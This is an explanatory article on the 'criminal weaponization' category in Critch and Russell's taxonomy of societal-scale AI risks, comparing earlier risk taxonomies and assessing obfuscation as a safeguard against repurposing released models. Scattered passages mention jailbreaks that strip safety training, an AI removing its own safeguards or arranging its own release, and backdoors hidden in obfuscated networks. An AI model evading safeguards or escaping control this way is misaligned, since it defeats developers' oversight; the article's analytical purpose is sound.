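# Criminal weaponization of AI in Critch and Russell's TASRA taxonomy

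## Deliberate misuse in lists of AI risks before 2023

Criminal weaponization is Type 5 of the six types of large-scale harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in *TASRA*, short for "a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" (Critch and Russell, 2023). It covers harm to a whole society, or sufficiently widespread harm to individuals, where the people who made the AI intended the harm and were not acting for a state. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell wrote the paper at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

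People sort AI risks because different causes call for different remedies. Better testing, for example, does little to stop a thief. Critch and Russell sorted risks by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the harm and whether those people acted deliberately. They thought this would help show where to look for new risks and which policies might work. Type 5 therefore depends on what an AI's creators wanted. But someone can also commit a crime with an AI system that others made for ordinary purposes. Several authors had dealt with that case before 2023, in different ways.

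### Misuse and decision trees

Deliberately using AI to do harm is usually called misuse. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define it as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that what counts as harmful depends on one's values, so they keep to cases that large parts of society would probably see as harmful. The definition applies regardless of who made the AI, so it covers both a gang that trains its own model and one that rents somebody else's.

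Critch and Russell built their taxonomy as a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, modeled on the fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use. Each answer leads either to another question or to a type, so the taxonomy is exhaustive, meaning every case falls under some type.

*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely et al., 2002), a NASA manual, describes how an analyst builds a fault tree by starting with an undesired "top event", such as the failure of a main engine, and working back to the events that would produce it. Logic gates join these causes. An AND gate means the event above it requires all the causes below it, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. One example in the manual has the form D = A · (B + C), where the dot stands for AND and the plus sign for OR, so D happens if A happens together with B or C.

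Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, had already drawn a tree of this kind for AI. Their top event is a global catastrophe that an AI far more intelligent than humans brings about, and six conditions must all hold for it to occur:

- It is possible for an AI to improve itself to that level.
- Somebody builds the self-improving system that starts the process.
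- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it.

None of the six singles out a builder who wants the catastrophe.

The comparison with fault trees holds only in part. Critch and Russell write that engineers use them to make sure they cover all possible failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against this reading, because a fault tree includes only the faults that contribute to its top event and that the analyst considers realistic. The 2023 taxonomy is exhaustive because its questions have yes-or-no answers, a feature that does not come from engineering practice. The two kinds of tree also treat crime differently, since a fault tree can join several causes under one AND gate and so show a careless developer and a criminal contributing to the same disaster, while a decision tree assigns the whole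 case to one type.

An exhaustive taxonomy is also easy to make. Critch and Russell point out that one could sort harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would cover every harm but be of no use. They count a taxonomy as useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. This standard is hard to meet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, criticizes existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk as difficult to use directly for decisions such as which safeguards to put first.

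### Sorting by cause and by target, 2015 to 2019

The earlier taxonomy that Critch and Russell discuss is by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies dangerous systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause was someone's intent, someone's mistake, the system's surroundings, or a change the system made to itself. The resulting matrix has eight cells, lettered a to h.

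| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | (a) design for harm; sabotage during development | (c) design errors, misaligned goals | (e) a complete AI from an unknown source, such as an alien signal | (g) a self-improving system that comes to pursue its own goals |
| After deployment | (b) hacking, false information, harmful orders | (d) undetected bugs, misread commands | (f) a cosmic ray that flips a bit | (h) a superhuman system that removes its own safeguards |

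Deliberate harm fills the first column of Yampolskiy's table. In cell a, he put military robots, cyber weapons, and software that people write to commit crimes while shielding themselves from legal responsibility. Such software might run an illegal market, trade on inside information, or break into computers. Cell b covers AI that was safe when its developers released it, but that someone later lies to, orders to do something illegal, or hacks. A hack can be as small as reversing one sign in the function that the system maximizes, which may cause a program meant to cure cancer to try to maximize the number of cases.

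Cells a and b nearly separate criminals who make an AI from criminals who get hold of somebody else's, but the rows are divided by time rather than by person. A janitor who sabotages a project before its release falls in cell a with the designer of a killer robot, even though the project's creators wanted no harm. This cell also includes both soldiers and criminals, and Yampolskiy called distinguishing a malevolent AI from a merely better military weapon an important problem for the field.

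He thought that AI made malevolent on purpose was the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because someone who designs for harm can also include every other kind of unsafe component. Nor can sceptics dismiss intended harm with their usual reply that the side effects of bad design may never show up in practice. Both arguments are about how bad the worst case could be, not how many people would want to build such a thing or be able to.

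Critch and Russell called Yampolskiy's taxonomy useful but not exhaustive, because "it presumed a unified intention" among the creators of a system. When several AI systems are involved and their builders had different aims, there may be no shared intention to classify. This is a fair criticism, although Yampolskiy did mention groups of AIs that are each safe alone but dangerous together. He put them in cell h, under causes internal to a system, which is an odd place for harm that arises between systems. The objection matters less for crime, because a criminal usually has a clear intention. The AI's creators may not share that intention, but cell b can include such cases.

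Three years later, Yampolskiy and 25 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which focused on attacks rather than on how the AI had become dangerous. It counted as malicious any practice "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". Anderljung and Hazell's later definition of misuse repeats a phrase from this report but drops the qualification that the outcomes be harmful "from the victim's point of view". The report covered anyone who deploys AI to undermine another's security and anyone who compromises an existing AI system to that end. It excluded indirect harm, such as the effects of mass unemployment, and harm between parties without malice, such as competitors who neglect safety as they race each other.

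The authors then divided attacks by what comes under attack:

- **Digital security:** automated hacking, or spear phishing, which means fraudulent messages tailored to one recipient.
- **Physical security:** armed drones, or self-driving cars that an attacker causes to crash.
- **Political security:** mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video.

The domains overlap, as the paper acknowledges, because hacking a machine can injure people and a physical attack can have a political purpose. The paper discusses states and gangs together throughout.

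Brundage and colleagues explain why AI would help attackers in more detail than Yampolskiy's paper does. A trained system can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, more computing power lets it do the task many more times, and software spreads easily. So more people can afford a given attack, each of them can carry it out more often, and victims who were once not worth the trouble become worth it. In spear phishing, for example, the attacker has to pick a target, research the target's friends and colleagues, and write something plausible in the right language. An attacker who automates that work may no longer even need to speak the language. In 2018 this was mostly a forecast, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented AI-based cyberattack outside security researchers' experiments.

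The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues also describes an armed delivery drone, an example that Critch and Russell use five years later without citing the report. Brundage and colleagues observe that an autonomous drone that delivers packages need not differ much in capability from one that delivers explosives. They add that cheap hobbyist drones had already let the Islamic State attack from the air, though not with automated aircraft. In their scenario "Terrorist repurposing of commercial AI systems", someone buys an ordinary cleaning robot with cash, hides a bomb in it and gets it into a ministry among the ministry's own robots of the same brand. The robot sweeps corridors until it detects the finance minister, then approaches her, and the bomb explodes. The manufacturer helps investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, but they find no further leads.

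The manufacturer in that story built the robot only to clean floors. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* therefore considered physical defenses and controls that extended well beyond the manufacturer. It discussed standards for drone makers, which seemed feasible because DJI held about 70% of the consumer market. It also considered restricting sales, registering users and controlling explosives.

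In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote that most people in the field divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person uses AI unethically, most clearly out of malice. In an accident, the system behaves in a way that nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, and they proposed a third perspective, structure, which covers the incentives and surroundings that make harm likely. To tell the perspectives apart, they imagine one person behaving differently. If that would greatly reduce the chance of harm, the person is a sensible place to intervene. If the risk would stay about the same, the structure is the better place to look.

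Their worked example is an accident, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking. They feared an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars while a new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

The same reasoning applies to crime. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural questions include whether a technology produces capabilities that spread easily and can be used for both good and bad ends. If we ask this about an armed drone, the explanation again includes the drone's makers and sellers, and the possible remedies go beyond catching the attacker. Critch and Russell cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, but for harm that nobody in particular is responsible for. In the article's own account of misuse, the last person in the causal chain is the one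 who used the technology, regardless of who built it.

### Sorting by developer, 2020

The closest predecessor of the 2023 taxonomy is *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which Critch wrote with David Krueger, then at the Montreal research institute MILA. The report deals only with human extinction, and its term for AI powerful enough to cause it is "prepotent". An AI technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change, even by unanimous agreement. It need not be generally intelligent, just as a virus can kill a far more complex organism by copying itself faster than the immune system can cope with. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI "misaligned" if humanity could not survive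 its deployment.

Critch and Krueger used an "exhaustive decision tree" to classify the ways such a system might come into operation. They were writing for AI developers, so they built the tree around them. Answering "yes" to a question settles the type, and answering "no" leads to the next question.

1. Was there no single team with primary responsibility for developing the technology? (Type 1a, uncoordinated development)
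2. Did the team fail to recognize that it was or would become prepotent? (Type 1b)
3. Did the team fail to recognize that it was or would become misaligned? (Type 1c)
4. Did the deployment happen without the team's voluntary permission? (Type 1d, involuntary deployment)
5. If none of these applies, the developers permitted it. (Type 1e, voluntary deployment)

Type 1d includes cases in which someone takes an AI from its developers. Hackers may copy the code and run it, perhaps without knowing what it is, or a military or terrorist group may seize it by force. The type also includes accidents, an AI that arranges its own release, and what Critch and Krueger call conversion, in which an AI already in use becomes lethal through events that its developers did not intend. Conversion can result from interaction with the outside world that the developers failed to control. The report does not mention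 criminals as a source of that interaction, but its wording is broad enough to include a criminal who tampers with a released system.

Type 1e covers developers who knowingly go ahead out of indifference to human survival, moral confusion or malice. The example of malice is a military or terrorist organization that builds the technology hoping to threaten its adversaries with it.

A terrorist group can appear under either type. The case is 1d if the group steals from a careful laboratory and 1e if it trains its own system, even if the weapon and victims are the same. For Type 1d, Critch and Krueger call for measures that enable well-meaning developers to recognize and prevent harmful uses of their inventions. For Type 1e, they want measures that keep misguided people from developing powerful AI, and some of these measures would also protect against theft.

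The questions are applied in order, so if thieves steal a system whose developers never realized how powerful it was, the case is classified at the second question as Type 1b, a failure of recognition, regardless of the theft. Type 1e does not distinguish between an army and a terrorist cell. Critch and Russell changed that in 2023, when they gave states a separate type and widened the scope from extinction to societal-scale harm. They kept the questions about what the creators expected, added one about whether the creators intended harm, and dropped the one about whether the developers had given permission.

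## Criminal weaponization in the 2023 paper

Critch and Russell arrive at Type 5 through five yes-or-no questions about the people who created an AI system. The questions cover only societal-scale harm, and Critch and Russell don't specify numerically how widespread harm to individuals must be to count. The taxonomy therefore leaves out a single murder by drone but could include a fraud that takes a little money from each of several million people.

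| Question about the creators | Answer | Resulting type | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were they one unified group? | No | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility | Many companies automate until their machines mostly supply one another and people lose control |
| Did they expect a large effect on society? | No | Type 2, "bigger than expected" | Artificial hate speech, which a company generated to test a filter, leaks online |
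| Did they expect harm? | No | Type 3, "worse than expected" | An email assistant gradually teaches its users to distrust each other |
| Did they intend the harm? | No | Type 4, willful indifference | A company keeps a profitable testing system despite its employees' worries about users |
| Were they acting for a state? | No | Type 5, criminal weaponization | Delivery-drone software carries explosives |
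| Were they acting for a state? | Yes | Type 6, state weaponization | Armies that fight with drones turn them on people |

A case reaches the tree's last question only if the answer to each of the first four is "yes". In a Type 5 case, then, a unified group made the AI, expected a large and harmful effect, wanted the harm, and did not work for a state. Critch and Russell briefly describe this branch as criminals creating AI to inflict harm, for instance for terrorism or to combat law enforcement.

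Critch and Russell sort risks by accountability to identify who has to change what. When many companies' systems interact badly and no single party is to blame, they call for new institutions to oversee those interactions worldwide. For developers who underestimate their own product, they suggest AI that predicts and limits its impact. For indifferent companies, they propose outside auditors and AI that those auditors can understand. When Critch announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, he called its decision tree the most important figure. He hoped the paper would make a case for "logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks", which he thought people outside his community often undervalue.

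The argument is exhaustive only if it is clear who "the creators" are, which is easy to establish for an email assistant but may be the main point in dispute for a crime.

### Two examples and no story

Critch and Russell illustrate each of the first four types with at least one fictional story. They give no story for criminal weaponization because they consider it "not difficult to envision" AI causing harm in the hands of people looking for trouble. They briefly mention two examples instead: someone could repurpose an algorithm that pilots delivery drones so that the drones carry explosive charges, or could change the goal of a therapy program so that it inflicts psychological trauma. They then ask how to prevent people from intentionally modifying AI for harmful purposes, and spend the rest of the discussion on one answer, a way to release software that is hard to take apart.

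The stories in the other sections make the decision tree's questions easier to answer. In the hate speech section, for example, the reader learns who trained the text generator, what they wanted it for and how little they expected to come of it. A drone carrying a bomb is easy to imagine without a story, but a full story would have had to introduce a manufacturer and an attacker, and then specify which of them the questions are about.

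Both examples begin with AI that somebody built for a harmless purpose, whereas the description in the tree begins with criminals who create AI. Critch and Russell do not discuss this difference.

### The drone in the tree

Suppose a firm writes software to fly parcels to its customers. A terrorist group gets hold of a copy, adapts it to carry explosives and attacks crowds in a dozen cities. If the firm is the creator, the classification depends on what the firm expected:

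- The software was a small research project, and nobody at the firm thought it would affect society much. This is Type 2. Critch and Russell's description of Type 2 even includes the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype, which is very nearly the drone example.
- The firm planned a national delivery service and expected it to do only good. This is Type 3.
- Engineers warned that the software would fly bombs just as well as parcels, and the managers sold it anyway because it was profitable. This is Type 4.

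The firm did not want anyone to die, so the questions cannot lead to Type 5 if they are about the firm. The same goes for the company behind the therapy program. Either example is Type 5 only if the person who altered the software counts as its creator.

The paper's wording offers some support for counting a terrorist who rewrites drone software as one of the software's creators. In introducing Type 2, Critch and Russell mention technology that is "modified relative to the likely intentions of its initial creators", which presumably allows for later creators. The support is limited because the phrase is about Type 2, where modification is one way a technology exceeds its makers' expectations.

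The hate speech story also fits this reading poorly. After the leak, people who want to incite hatred start using the generated text as "scientifically proven insults". They intend harm, and they do it with the output of an AI system that others built. Critch and Russell still classify the story as Type 2 because the company did not expect its test data to get out, so the questions here are plainly about the company. One could reply that the people spreading hatred only reuse the text and never touch the generator, so they hardly count as creators. That reply works, but it means that malicious intent alone does not make a case Type 5.

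### Built, altered or used as it is

A gang that trains its own model to defraud people is easy to classify because the criminals are also the creators, and the decision tree leads directly to Type 5. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) compare a system designed for harm to a weapon, and a general-purpose system to a hammer, which people can still use to hurt others. They count harm as intentional if either the builder or the user intended it.

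Their example of a system deliberately created for harm is PoisonGPT, a language model that spreads misinformation. The security company Mithril Security made it as a demonstration by editing an existing open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and change) rather than building a new one.

The best defence of Critch and Russell's reading is that whoever turns a harmless system into a harmful one has created the harmful system. The firm made a parcel drone, but the terrorists who turned it into a flying bomb made the object that killed people. This view fits a taxonomy based on whose actions led to the harm, and it fits the word "weaponization", which describes something a person does to a thing that already exists. On this view, both of the paper's examples belong in Type 5, as Critch and Russell intended.

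European law contains a similar idea. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, in the July 2026 text on the European Commission's website, describes how a third party can become the legal "provider" of a high-risk AI system, a category with stricter duties. For example, it can substantially modify such a system, or change the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it generally still has to tell the new one about known limitations and failures. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

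The parallel is limited because the law assigns duties of testing and documentation and does not classify crimes. It also sets a much higher bar for modifications to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies one of these models becomes its provider only by using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Commission wants to spare small developers the paperwork, but this threshold would be far too lenient as a test of who created a weapon. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that someone adapting a model that was trained to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons could override that training, and they cite research in which such safety training was removed cheaply. Classification under Type 5 should therefore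 depend more on what a modification does than on how much computing power it uses.

However, treating the alterer as the creator leaves the original firm out of the classification, even though that firm would have to make its software hard to take apart before releasing it. Critch and Krueger avoided this problem in 2020 by separating AI that outsiders steal or convert from AI that malicious developers build. The 2023 tree, on its most favorable reading, puts both in Type 5, although protecting other people's software does not affect a gang that builds its own model.

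The paper does not settle which type covers a criminal's use of unmodified AI. A fraudster who asks an ordinary chatbot to write convincing letters to pensioners has not created an AI. If the taxonomy's questions are applied to the chatbot's developer, the case falls under Type 2, 3 or 4, much like the leaked hate speech. Yet Critch and Russell say in their abstract that they cover "risks from deliberate misuse", and a reader would naturally look for the fraudster under the type with "criminal" in its name.

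*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, has nearly the opposite gap. It defines misuse as a user intentionally having the AI cause harm "against the intent of the developer". This covers the fraudster but not the gang with its own model, because there the developer wants the harm too. The 2020 report doesn't cover unaltered AI that helps people make weapons, since Critch and Krueger set aside "hazardous deliverables", including any chemical or biological weapons that AI might help develop.

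It can also be hard to tell whether someone has altered a system at all. Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another party's model, which excludes people who use a model as it is. Their definition of modification includes fine-tuning (further training) and scaffolding, which means surrounding a model with software that extends what it can do. Scaffolding can leave every parameter of the model unchanged. Some of the research they cite on defeating safety features concerns jailbreaks, which require only a cleverly written prompt. A fraudster with a good jailbreak gets much the same result as one who retrained the model, without changing the model itself.

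The drone example has this problem as well. The other example, changing a therapy program's goal, is clearly an alteration, but a drone that can deliver two kilograms of books may need no software changes to deliver two kilograms of explosives. Critch and Russell evidently had modification in mind, though, since they ask next how to prevent it.

Stretching "creator" further, to cover anybody who gives a system a harmful purpose, would make it mean hardly more than "user". The European rule about changing a system's intended purpose suggests a similarly broad definition, but it would be simpler to ask directly who intended the harm.

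In a later paper, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Critch and Tsimerman consider events in which all or almost all humans are killed. They first ask whether anyone intended the killing, and if so, whether it was states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. In their scenario about individuals, companies sell realistic simulations of the world for business and entertainment, and terrorists use them to rehearse killing everyone. They classify this scenario under individuals no matter who wrote the simulator. Critch and Tsimerman also describe the 2023 taxonomy as sorting risks by whether there was an intent to do harm, and of what kind, without mentioning creators. Critch may have thought of it this way all along, but the 2023 tree works differently.

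### Where Type 5 ends

None of the five questions is about the law. "Criminal" in Type 5 covers any non-state group that intends societal-scale harm, even if its actions are legal where it operates. This could include a large company. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a robotics firm in conflict with governments releases lethal pathogens from drones. They classify this under institutions, separately from terrorists, but if the firm had built the AI, it would belong with terrorists in Type 5 of the 2023 tree. A company that broke the law without intending to hurt anyone would not be in Type 5.

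The order of the questions produces some odd results. A vandal might write a self-spreading program to wreck one rival's computers, and the program might go on to shut down hospitals across a continent. He intended harm but did not expect a large effect on society, so his case is classified as Type 2 at the second question, before the question about intent. Critch and Tsimerman handle the equivalent problem with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. If someone sets out to kill some people and almost everyone dies, they count all the deaths as intentional.

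Many small criminals acting separately are also hard to classify. Ten thousand unconnected fraudsters, each with a homemade AI tool, could together do societal-scale harm. Since they are not a unified group, they fall under Type 1 at the first question, and the paper's main remedy for Type 1 is oversight of interacting companies. Critch and Russell's description of Type 5 allows for more than one criminal entity, so they may not have intended this result. They would need to explain how separate criminals get past the first question.

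Criminal weaponization is hard to distinguish from Type 4 when the motive is profit. Critch and Russell describe Type 4 as harm that creators willingly allow as a side effect of a primary goal, such as profit, which is also the primary goal of most thieves. But a fraudster gains money only if the victims lose it, so their loss is a means to the profit rather than a side effect.

Philosophers have long studied this distinction, mainly to decide when causing harm is permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers. One kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, while the other attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Only the first intends the deaths, even if the number is the same. Classifying harms with the tree requires a way to tell these two cases apart, but not a judgment about which bombing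 is permissible.

Extortion shows how hard it can be to distinguish intended harm from side effects. A gang might use AI to lock hospital records until the hospitals pay. It might prefer that no patient die, which would make any deaths a side effect. But if the gang chose hospitals because danger to patients makes hospitals pay quickly, the danger is part of the plan, and it seems strained to say that the gang intends the danger but not the deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "problem of closeness" and reports no clear resolution.

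Critch and Russell's own story for Type 4 is also hard to separate from criminal weaponization. Their fictional company, X-corp, automatically tests changes to its product and keeps those that attract users. The system learns to make users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. The harm brings in the customers, so it is hardly a side effect of the business. The story stays in Type 4 because no person chose the method and the managers never found it convenient to look closely. A manager who understood the method and kept it because it worked would be hard to distinguish from the extortionist.

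The encyclopedia also describes research by the philosopher Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call an outcome intentional when they disapprove of it. Someone sorting cases with the tree could therefore easily put a gang in Type 5 and a respectable company in Type 4 for doing much the same thing.

Type 6 differs from Type 5 only in the answer to the last question, whether the creators acted for a state. For an army's laboratory the answer is obvious. For hackers whom a government pays and protects, it is less so, and Critch and Russell give no test. International lawyers have one. The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body, treats private persons' conduct as a state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Its commentary discusses two courts that applied different standards:

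- The International Court of Justice considered the contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom the United States supported. It held that general dependence and support were not enough to make all their conduct attributable to the United States.
- The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted "overall control", which had to go beyond money and equipment and include a part in planning and supervising military operations.

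The Commission noted that the tribunal, which tries individuals, was deciding which rules of humanitarian law applied, not whether a state was responsible. The Commission left the degree of control to be judged case by case. Under either standard, a gang stays in Type 5 if a government only pays for its AI. The Commission also treats a rebel movement's conduct as the state's if the movement becomes the new government, so a rebel group's AI weapon could move from Type 5 to Type 6 if the rebels win.

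The distinction between criminal and state weaponization may not matter much when choosing safeguards. Critch and Russell write that tools against criminal weaponization could also stop states that lack strong AI laboratories. For more capable states, they suggest other measures, such as AI that helps hostile governments negotiate. The choice of safeguard thus depends on whether the attacker needs someone else's AI. A criminal group able to train a powerful model itself would be in the same position as a capable state, because it would not need to take apart anyone's released software.

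## The paper's proposed safeguard and its progress since 2023

In 2023, Critch and Russell proposed a safeguard for well-meaning developers who want to give the public a useful program but keep criminals from its most harmful uses. Developers would put a filter in front of the program and then scramble the two together so that nobody could remove the filter. Critch and Russell call their example "industry-ready" but concede that the scrambling methods with the best security proofs were too slow to use.

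### The scene-description tool

The example is a tool, D, that takes a picture and returns a paragraph describing it. Its developers want to release D without letting anyone use it to target or study individuals. They decide that it should refuse any picture with a person in it, and any picture that someone has digitally altered, for instance to add or remove a person.

One approach is to train a new version, D′, only on acceptable pictures and hope it does badly on the rest. Critch and Russell doubt this would work, because what a model learns from some pictures may carry over to others. A model that has seen many statues, coats and bicycles might describe a cyclist quite well. Training can also be too expensive for the developers to repeat.

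Critch and Russell would instead leave D as it is and train a simpler program, A, which only judges whether a picture is acceptable. They combine the two in a program called SD, for "safe descriptor", which works as follows:

1. SD gives the picture to A.
2. If A accepts the picture, SD gives it to D and returns D's description.
3. If A rejects the picture, SD returns the words "unacceptable scene".

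Releasing SD itself would achieve little, since a hacker could extract D intact and run it without A. The developers instead run SD through an obfuscator, Ob, which rewrites a program's code, and release only the result, Ob(SD). This gives the same output as SD for every picture, but its code is so scrambled that nobody can easily separate D from A.

Because the outputs are the same, Ob(SD) also repeats every mistake that A makes. Suppose, for illustration, that A refuses 99.9% of forbidden pictures. Then 1,000 of every million submitted get through, however good the obfuscation. Anyone with a copy can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, about 700 attempts would give an even chance of at least one forbidden description, and 3,000 would give a 95% chance.

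In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved under cryptographic assumptions that for some language models no efficient outside filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This result applies only partly to the picture tool. A prompt can ask a language model for almost anything, whereas D does one thing with a picture, and whether a picture shows a person is a much narrower question than whether a request is harmful. But A is simpler than D, so D may well be able to detect a person in some pictures where A cannot.

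A filter also needs the relevant information, which makes the picture tool an easier case than the paper's delivery drone. A picture usually contains enough to judge whether someone is in it, but the drone's flight software may receive nothing that distinguishes books from explosives.

### What the obfuscator guarantees

Software companies have long obfuscated their products to protect intellectual property, but attackers have usually broken their improvised methods eventually. Critch and Russell therefore want methods with rigorous proofs and propose indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Boaz Barak and other cryptographers introduced iO in 2001 as a fallback. They had found that no general method can achieve the more natural goal of rewriting every program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what one could learn by running it.

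The definition is about circuits, which are programs written as fixed networks of logic gates. An obfuscator has to return a circuit that gives the same output as the original for every input and is not unmanageably larger. The security guarantee concerns pairs of circuits. Let C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output for every input, and let T be any efficient test that examines a circuit and answers 0 or 1. Then

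|Pr[T(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[T(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ ε,

where Pr means probability and ε is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the user raises a security setting λ. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and another x² + 2x + 1. After obfuscation, nobody can efficiently tell which formula the programmer wrote.

This guarantee does not ensure that any particular part of a program is hidden. For example, if a program prints a password, so does its obfuscated version. The definition also does not directly imply that D is safe inside Ob(SD), so showing this takes a further argument. Suppose there is another program with the same size and outputs as SD, from which nobody could efficiently recover the ability to describe people. Then nobody could efficiently recover that ability from Ob(SD) either, because an attack that worked on one obfuscated program and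 failed on the other could be used to tell them apart. The developers would not have to write this other program, because the argument only requires that it exist.

Critch and Russell write that iO can serve as Ob but do not work through this step, and their doubt about D′ makes the step less certain. If skill at describing empty streets carries over to streets with people, any program that does the permitted job well may contain most of what an attacker needs. Someone could also use the released program's answers to help train a new describer. Obfuscation cannot prevent this because it leaves the answers unchanged.

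### Efficiency

Critch and Russell leave open whether researchers can make iO more efficient for programs relevant to AI, such as neural networks. They also leave open whether iO can rest on more secure assumptions, which would give more confidence that future AI will not break it.

The simplest possible obfuscator is a table that lists a program's output for every input. Two programs that behave identically have the same table, so the table meets the definition of iO perfectly, but it is inefficient for long inputs. It has 1,024 rows if the input is 10 bits long and about 18 quintillion if the input is 64 bits long. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, is about 1.2 million bits. A usable scheme has to obfuscate programs with inputs of that length without listing every case.

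Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* that iO for circuits would also give a way to obfuscate neural networks, so neural networks do not need a separate theory. The theorem shows that this is possible in principle, but it does not solve the problem of speed. Such obfuscation could also hide a backdoor that the model's own maker had planted.

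Recent schemes build iO from functional encryption, in which a special key reveals the result of a computation on encrypted data without revealing the data. To run a program obfuscated this way, a computer must repeat the encryption procedure recursively for each bit of the input. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces the repeated encryption with matrix multiplication. In their June 2026 revision, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park still write that iO "remains far from practical".

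The estimated speedup for converting functional encryption to iO is at least 2¹¹⁸-fold, or more than 10³⁵. But that conversion now takes less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the estimated running time, and nearly all of the rest goes to decryption, which Diamond iO does not eliminate. Multiplying the speedup by that share suggests that the old conversion took a few hundred times as long as the whole evaluation takes now, so the overall speedup would be a factor of hundreds. This estimate is rough because the speedup figure is a minimum and the share is a maximum.

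The same team planned to go beyond estimates in 2026. In the project's roadmap, *Machina iO*, PSE, a cryptography group connected with the Ethereum Foundation, set a target of obfuscating and running a program with at least 64 input bits by the end of September. PSE described this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale", and in May it put overall progress at 10%. It was more cautious in an April draft of the roadmap, where it promised that at Devcon, a conference for Ethereum developers, it would present a demonstration for an input of about that size "or its concrete estimation".

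It is unclear whether the team met the target. On August 25, with five weeks to go, the newest article about iO on the PSE blog was from May, and the blog listed no announcement of a 64-bit result. Even if the team succeeded in September, a 64-bit input is only about one nineteen-thousandth the size of the picture above. Input length is also only part of the difficulty, because the obfuscator would have to process all of D and A, and a good image model can have many millions of parameters.

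Special hardware is another possible route. In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) store a secret key in a tamper-proof device and use it to run an obfuscated circuit with little overhead. They call their test the first practical demonstration of iO. The test circuit, a standard benchmark called C-17, has only five input bits, so a 32-row table of its outputs would also obfuscate it. They argue that the method works for much larger circuits too. But every user would need the device, so a developer could not just put a file online. The protection would also fail if anyone extracted the key.

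### Security against AI

Whether AI could break iO depends on the mathematical problems that a given scheme relies on. According to Saha and colleagues, recent theoretical constructions rest on well-studied assumptions, which partly answers Critch and Russell's second question. Diamond iO takes more risk to gain speed. It relies on the well-known learning with errors (LWE) problem and on two related assumptions, evasive LWE and all-product LWE. Suegami and colleagues, who introduced all-product LWE, explain why a known attack does not work against it, but their roadmap still listed outside attempts to break both newer assumptions among the tasks for 2026.

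In LWE, someone chooses a secret list of numbers and publishes many equations that the list nearly satisfies, each with a small random error. Ordinary algebra would recover the secret if not for these errors. They make recovering it equivalent to a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Researchers were already using AI on LWE in 2025. *TAPAS (2025)*, a collection of datasets for this work, describes training a model on millions of LWE equations to predict the right-hand side from the left. If the model does better than chance, it must have learned something about the secret. Such models match or outperform older attacks under certain conditions, but they are far from breaking LWE in general.

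AI systems have since found new attacks by doing mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was then a candidate for a United States standard. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message. Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The person supervising it was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Specialists had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness.

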